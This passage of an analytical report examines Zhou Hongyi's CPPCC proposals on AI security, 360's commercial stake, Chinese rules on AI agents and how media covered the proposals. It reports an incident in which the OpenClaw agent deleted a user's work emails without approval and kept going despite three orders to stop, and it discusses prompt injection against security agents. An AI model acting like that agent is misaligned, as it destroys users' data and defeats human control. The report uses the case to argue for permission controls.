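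360 fits the first request very closely. In May 2025, Huanqiu reported that 360 had spent 30 billion yuan over ten years, trained a security model on two decades of its own data and built a "complete security solution" that was already used in government, energy, finance and education. The company was also leading a large-model security alliance with research institutes, universities and major companies. In November, Hu said traditional security firms lack a deep understanding of AI and model developers lack experience fighting attackers. He concluded the industry needed a leading company with both strengths, and described 360 as one of the few that could offer a mature product.

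360 had been building this business before the proposal. China Daily reported in 2024 that 360's security model had six parts, for jobs such as detecting attacks, tracing their source and protecting data, and that buyers of the company's standard products would get the model free. Much of this is AI that helps with ordinary cybersecurity, which is different from protecting an AI agent, and a company that is good at tracing hackers may still be poor at detecting prompt injection.

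Zhou's financial interest doesn't make his description of the risks wrong, and there are good reasons to consult security firms like his. They see attacks that victims keep quiet about, and they know which defences customers switch on. For example, Qi Xiangdong's firm, Qi An Xin, detected many attacks on DeepSeek in early 2025, according to China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025). A ministry that refused to listen to anyone with a product to sell would lose much of the available expertise.

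The word "complete" in the policy would favour large companies with a product for every layer, yet the best detector in Liu's tests was a small model that does one job. Supporting the most effective product at each layer would be fairer and probably safer. The alliance has a similar problem, because the companies that sell the products would lead the body that tests them. If members shared test data and then trained on it, they could all repeat PIGuard's misleading success. An independent laboratory that tested products with unpublished attacks could avoid this, especially if it published false alarms as well as catch rates.

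It may also be early to spread these products across the economy. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) wrote in *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* that defences for AI were still exploratory and becoming harder to test. CAICT is a research institute under the industry ministry, one of the bodies that might have to carry out Zhou's requests.

### Qi Xiangdong's position

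Qi has moved closer to Zhou's view, though the two were never complete opposites. In 2023 remarks that ChinaTalk translated, Qi objected to relying on AI alone and preferred "human + machine" defences because he saw cybersecurity as a contest between people on both sides. He also recommended training security models to detect threats and find vulnerabilities.

By March 2026 Qi was himself recommending "using AI against AI". He told China Electronics News that it would keep security ahead of the risks, but presented it as one of three measures, along with layered protection throughout an AI application's life and clear legal duties with tighter control of permissions and content. Qi also has products to sell, and said in the same interview that his company's AI platform judged security alerts with over 95% accuracy.

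In an article for Huanqiu that month, Qi wrote that his company's security robots handle routine incidents while staff concentrate on advanced threats and strategy. His own CPPCC proposal in 2026 covered identity and authorisation as well as the security of AI applications. He illustrated the danger with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had become popular in China. He said a safety director at Meta had used it to tidy a mailbox and told it not to act without approval, but it deleted the work emails and continued despite three orders to stop.

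This example supports Qi's emphasis on permissions. The instruction to wait for approval was only more text for the agent to read, and the agent did not follow it. If the mail system itself had required a person's confirmation before deleting anything, the agent's failure to obey would have done little harm. Reports of Zhou's 2025 proposal mention the need for "effective security controls" on knowledge bases but say much less about limiting an agent's powers.

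### Security agents in the 2026 proposals

In 2026, Zhou again asked for government support, this time for security agents. According to Ma, he wanted the government to help companies with "both security and AI capabilities" develop agents that deal with vulnerabilities and trace attacks. He wanted these agents used in critical information infrastructure and the industrial internet. He also suggested public platforms to help small and medium-sized firms build agents cheaply. Lv and Zhu's *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power* describes a separate proposal on the chips and computing centres that would run these agents.

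His reason was the rise of "hacker agents", which he said had turned cyber conflict from people against people into people against machines. If an attacker's software can try new methods all night, a defence that waits until morning for an analyst will be too slow. Huanqiu reported that he repeated the argument at an industry meeting in April and predicted that China could have around ten billion agents within three to five years, which would be too many for any organisation to check by hand.

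But a security agent is riskier than a security model that only gives warnings. It needs powerful access to repair a server or cut off an account, and it has to read emails, logs and files that attackers have written. A successful prompt injection could therefore make it disconnect a healthy system or leave an infected one running. Zhou called in September 2026 for controls to interrupt and block agents. Those controls would have to cover security agents too, and the most drastic actions should probably still need a person's approval.

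### Chinese rules and warnings on agents

OpenClaw prompted official warnings in the same month as the 2026 session. Li (2026) reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that Chinese regulators told companies to restrict the agent's access to sensitive data, tighten access controls and audit its logs. The regulators also prohibited unprotected use in finance and other key industries. The risks behind the alerts included prompt injection and data leaks. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner advised users to give agents only the minimum access they need.

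On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry jointly issued broader guidelines on agents, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates the text. The guidelines distinguish between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions that an agent may take alone. The user keeps the final say even over the last group. In the pump company, an agent might sort quotations by itself, ask before placing an order and never be allowed to send designs outside the firm.

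The guidelines include some of what Zhou wanted, such as research on attack detection and tools that find and block abnormal behaviour by agents. They also encourage third-party testing, which would be a better way to assess products like his than tests by an alliance of their sellers. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to allow and can require registration, testing and product recalls. Office and entertainment agents are regulated more lightly, mainly through self-assessment and industry rules. There is no public evidence that Zhou's proposals influenced the guidelines.

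Most of what came next was voluntary or technical. In June, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) described a national standard for connecting agents and giving them digital identities. In July, Baidu and other companies signed a pact on agents and personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In September, the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which focuses more on agents but is not mandatory. A legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) still expected regulators to use the framework as a benchmark.

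ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that CAICT and 19 other organisations launched a convention on agent development in November. Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were involved. Like Zhou's alliance, the convention brings together large companies and a research institute, and its eight measures include better defences against attacks. But it also covers consumer rights, compatibility between companies' agents and faster adoption in industry, and it is led by a state institute rather than a security company.

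## How Chinese media reported the proposals

Reports of Zhou's proposals differ considerably in which requests they include, even when published in the same week. In March 2025, China Daily reported only his request that regulators tolerate hallucinations, while Global Times included it in a longer article about using AI to protect AI.

### How the coverage is produced

Newspapers interview well-known CPPCC members just before or during the session. The China Securities Journal published its interview with Peng on 2 March 2023, two days before that year's session opened. In 2025 a photograph in China Daily showed Zhou giving an interview before the opening meeting on 4 March.

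Outlets also publish round-ups with a photograph of each entrepreneur and a few sentences about them. China Daily's *Voices of tech entrepreneurs from the two sessions* (2018) listed Zhou eighth, under the key word "cybersecurity". In *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions*, Zhang (2019) used one sentence to describe Zhou's plan for telecom carriers, research institutes, state-owned companies and private security organisations to build a shared "cyber security brain". The plan resembles the alliance he asked for in 2025. China Daily ran similar lists every year from 2022 to 2025. Zhou's entries from 2023 to 2025 include only his own views.

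Some papers seem to work from written material. In March 2024 China Electronics News, which the industry ministry supervises, said it had compiled the "core content" of members' proposals. Shared wording in reports of Zhou's proposals also suggests that he or his company gave reporters a text. In 2025 Huanqiu and China Daily made the case for flexible regulation in the same order and nearly the same words, from moderate tolerance of hallucinations to more companies copying DeepSeek's success. China Daily published a day later and could have translated Huanqiu's article, but its summary has a line about creativity and accuracy that Huanqiu's lacks.

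If such a text existed, it was either the proposal or a press summary of it, so Zhou's proposal probably included the request for flexible regulation. The evidence is weaker for the requests about knowledge bases and agents, because both detailed accounts of them come from one publisher.

### 2023: three lengths of the same story

According to Peng's headline, progress on large models needed companies and research institutes to innovate together. The article covers all three proposals and gives Zhou's reasons for each. The China Securities Journal belongs to the state news agency Xinhua and writes for investors, which may explain why it treats the growth of 360's market as good news.

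The same page carried an interview with Zhou's rival Qi Xiangdong, including a passage headed, roughly, "beware the negative effects of ChatGPT". Zhou's interview contained no such warning about AI and security. According to Qi's interview, his company, Qi An Xin, had earned 6.63 billion yuan in revenue in 2022 and returned to profit. Qi predicted that demand for cybersecurity would not shrink, and pointed out that security took about 3% of IT budgets in China, compared with more than 16% at American civilian agencies.

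Jiemian News, a Shanghai business site, published a few paragraphs in English. Its headline was also about cooperation between companies and research institutes, and its only direct quotation from Zhou is the phrase "AI era". The article mentions the open-source projects and the help for small firms but leaves out city security, so readers would not learn that Zhou, who heads a security company, had made a security proposal. It correctly identifies Zhou as a CPPCC member but describes the proposals as a submission to the National People's Congress.

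Ma's entry in China Daily is three sentences long, under a heading about chatbots, urban safety and "digital common wealth". The last phrase is probably an awkward translation of "common prosperity", Xi Jinping's slogan for reducing inequality, and it does not appear in Peng's article. Ma includes the city security centres but leaves out the open-source projects. She places the centres in the plans of industrial parks, whereas Peng also lists provinces, cities and counties, so the request is much larger in Chinese than it sounds in English.

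### 2024: three newspapers and one company's scissors

*Adviser urges focus on AI security* (Cui, 2024), published in China Daily on 5 March, is the longest report of 2024. Despite the headline, five of its twelve paragraphs are about competition with the United States, and only one sentence, at the end, covers Zhou's proposal. Zhou said that OpenAI's video generator Sora showed how far China was behind, but that Chinese companies could close the gap with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, within one to two years. He expected them to catch up quickly once others had shown the way, especially if those others released open-source projects.

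When 360 reposted the article on its forum, it kept only the last five paragraphs, starting with the words "Besides closely following the development of AI". The seven paragraphs it cut included Zhou's admission that China was behind and his remarks about the Pentagon and OpenAI. The company may have just wanted a short extract, but anyone who read only the post would think the article was entirely about security.

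This matters for the other two outlets in the post because the originals of their articles have not been found. In the extract from China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, Zhou talks about manufacturing and "new quality productive forces", Xi's slogan for growth driven by advanced technology. According to the extract from China News Service, a state agency that serves many Chinese readers overseas, China must secure its models early or face restrictions in international competition. Its heading calls "changing lanes to overtake" an inevitable choice.

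360 chose the extracts, so they don't show that each outlet chose the angle that suited its readers. The China Daily example shows how much the choice of extract can change an article's apparent subject. The slogan also appeared in several places that week. 360 used it to introduce its post, China Electronics News built a feature around it, and China Daily included it in its round-up of 7 March.

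That round-up also describes the security proposal differently from Cui's report two days earlier. Cui reported a request for standards and evaluations, which would put obligations on companies that develop models. In the round-up, Zhou asks government departments to encourage enterprises "to enhance both security and AI capabilities". The proposal may well have contained both requests. The second resembles his 2025 request to support lead companies with complete "security + AI" products, so the English wording may obscure a request to support firms like 360, though only the Chinese text could settle this.

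Lv reported for the financial news service Yicai that Zhou had three proposals on AI and security, but the article described only his views on smaller industry models. The headline named Xiaomi's Lei Jun, a better-known entrepreneur than Zhou.

### 2025: leniency or protection

Global Times and Huanqiu belong to People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Their reports are versions of the same material, so they are not independent sources. China Daily, which the party's publicity department runs, published its summary on the morning of 9 March, after one of these reports and before the other.

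The table shows which of Zhou's main points appear in each report. It also includes the Finance Associated Press article by Fu, published on 4 March.

| Point | Huanqiu, 8 March | Global Times, 9 March | China Daily, 9 March | Fu, 4 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate some hallucinations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compare with the internet's safe harbour | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hallucination is very serious in medicine, law and finance | Yes | No | No | No |
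| Risks from knowledge bases | Yes | Yes | No | Briefly |
| Risks from agents | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Use security models for protection | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Support lead companies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Form a security alliance | Yes | No | No | No |

Huanqiu placed Zhou last in a feature on four CPPCC members and technology, after a computer scientist, a nuclear fusion researcher and an aircraft designer. The heading of his section includes the slogan "using models to control models". Global Times ran a separate article on him with a version of the slogan, "using AI to secure AI", in the headline.

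The English article also makes Zhou sound less certain. In Chinese he said that once a model has learned a company's important documents, it will reveal their contents to anyone who asks. In English there is only "a risk" that the model "could inadvertently disclose" what it has learned. The English describes the risk more accurately but is milder than what he said. It also puts the warning about "systemic risks in the entire production environment" in quotation marks, although in Chinese this is the reporters' paraphrase. Global Times says that Zhou spoke to the paper on Sunday 9 March, but Huanqiu had published most of the same remarks the day before. He may have repeated himself, but the English article looks more like an adaptation with some new material, such as the example about drug molecules. The Chinese is the safer source for his exact words.

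China Daily's two paragraphs include only Zhou's case for flexible regulation. They leave out his warning about medicine, law and finance, which makes his position sound more permissive than it was. They also omit his request to support companies that sell AI security, the part that would most clearly benefit 360.

Fu's article is mainly about fake news, fraud and attacks on DeepSeek. It gives Zhou two short paragraphs and Qi considerably more space. In an interview on the eve of the session, Zhou divided DeepSeek's security problems into at least four levels: the base model, the user's side, data in the knowledge base, and what the rough English translation calls the "model-to-model" problem. The last is probably a mistranslation of *yi mo zhi mo* ("using models to control models"), which is Zhou's remedy rather than one of the dangers. The article does not mention flexible regulation.

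*CPPCC member Zhou Hongyi talks DeepSeek, AI development*, an interview of under four minutes by the state broadcaster CGTN from that year's session, provides some separate evidence for the security request. According to *Zhou Hongyi on AI safety*, a transcript on the interview database CEOInterviews, Zhou said "we've also suggested the country use a related security model". This shows he regarded the idea as a suggestion to the state, though he did not mention a CPPCC proposal in that sentence.

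### Criticism, commercial interest and follow-up

None of these reports includes an assessment of Zhou's proposals by an outside expert, a regulator or a customer. Other people appear in the longer articles, but only to present their own ideas. No Chinese article criticising the proposals was found, though critics may have posted on Weibo or WeChat, where old posts are hard to find from outside.

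The reports identify Zhou as 360's founder or chairman, so readers could guess that he had a commercial interest. But neither Huanqiu nor Global Times mentioned in March 2025 that 360 sold the kind of protection he wanted the government to support. In May, Huanqiu did describe the company's investment and its security model, but presented them as an achievement. It introduced the passage with *ju liaojie* (据了解), "it is understood", a stock phrase that lets a reporter avoid naming a source.

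Peng's 2023 article mixes the proposals with the company's business more openly. It describes 360's city centres as built on a "city digital security brain", a name very similar to the "cyber security brain" in Zhou's 2019 proposal. Ma's summary says that the plan for small firms is based on "360's practice". A careful reader can see the connection from these details, but neither reporter asked whether a rival's product would work as well.

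Lack of space does not fully explain why Zhou's requests lacked detail. In Huanqiu's 2025 feature, the computer scientist Zhang Yunquan proposed that the state refuse permission for new AI computing centres that fail a test of training or running large models. Zhou had about as much room but gave no comparable test for deciding which errors regulators should tolerate or which security products deserved support, and a reporter could have asked him for one.

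No report of an official reply to the 2023, 2024 or 2025 proposals has turned up. Newspapers could ask about one each March, when the same members return. In 2026 the reporter Ma Jun, who had worked on the 2025 feature, interviewed Zhou again for Huanqiu, under a headline about agents changing cybersecurity. The interview opens with Zhou's new subjects, platforms for agents and the wider use of security agents.

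All these outlets belong to the party, the state or state-owned media groups, and the Two Sessions are a major political event that they are expected to cover respectfully. This expectation probably discourages hard questions, but a dozen or so articles about one man cannot show how Chinese journalists treat CPPCC proposals in general. Some of the articles are lists, a format that leaves little room for questions in any country.

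### Readers abroad

Much of what foreigners can read about the proposals comes from the same few articles. The CPPCC's English website carried Cui's report under a new headline, with "CPPCC member" in place of "national political adviser". 360 also published an extract, so a search engine may list three versions of the same interview as separate sources.

In 2023, ChinaTalk translated Zhou's request for a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI" into English. The newsletter introduced it as "an AI investment model copied from the Americans", but the translated passage is about companies and research institutes working together and does not mention investment. That description better fits the proposal from Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek, who asked for investment agreements modelled on the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. ChinaTalk said that iFlytek was partly state-owned and that its surveillance technology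 might have been used in Xinjiang, but described 360 only as a leading cybersecurity software firm. Because the newsletter covered AI, it left out Zhou's proposals on city security and small firms. One reader commented that the lack of any mention of AI safety in the delegates' plans was "quite worrisome".

Two years later, *Open Questions for China’s Open-Source AI Regulation*, an article on the American law and policy website Just Security, called Zhou a "Representative of the 14th National People's Congress". He was a member of the 14th National Committee of the CPPCC, and the shared number may have caused the mistake. English texts from China also confuse the two bodies. Jiemian News had reported that his 2023 proposals went to the National People's Congress, and the translation of Fu's article renders "Two Sessions" as "the National People's Congress and the National People's Congress".

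The error wrongly implies that Zhou can vote on legislation. Just Security also wrote that the NPC and the CPPCC had "already called for stronger legislation" on AI security breaches. But the calls Fu reported came from individual deputies and members, and one deputy's suggestion carries far less weight than a decision by the legislature.

Just Security cited Zhou only for his praise of DeepSeek's open-source strategy. The article ends with the question of how China will balance open innovation against national security, which Zhou addressed directly in his request for flexible regulation.
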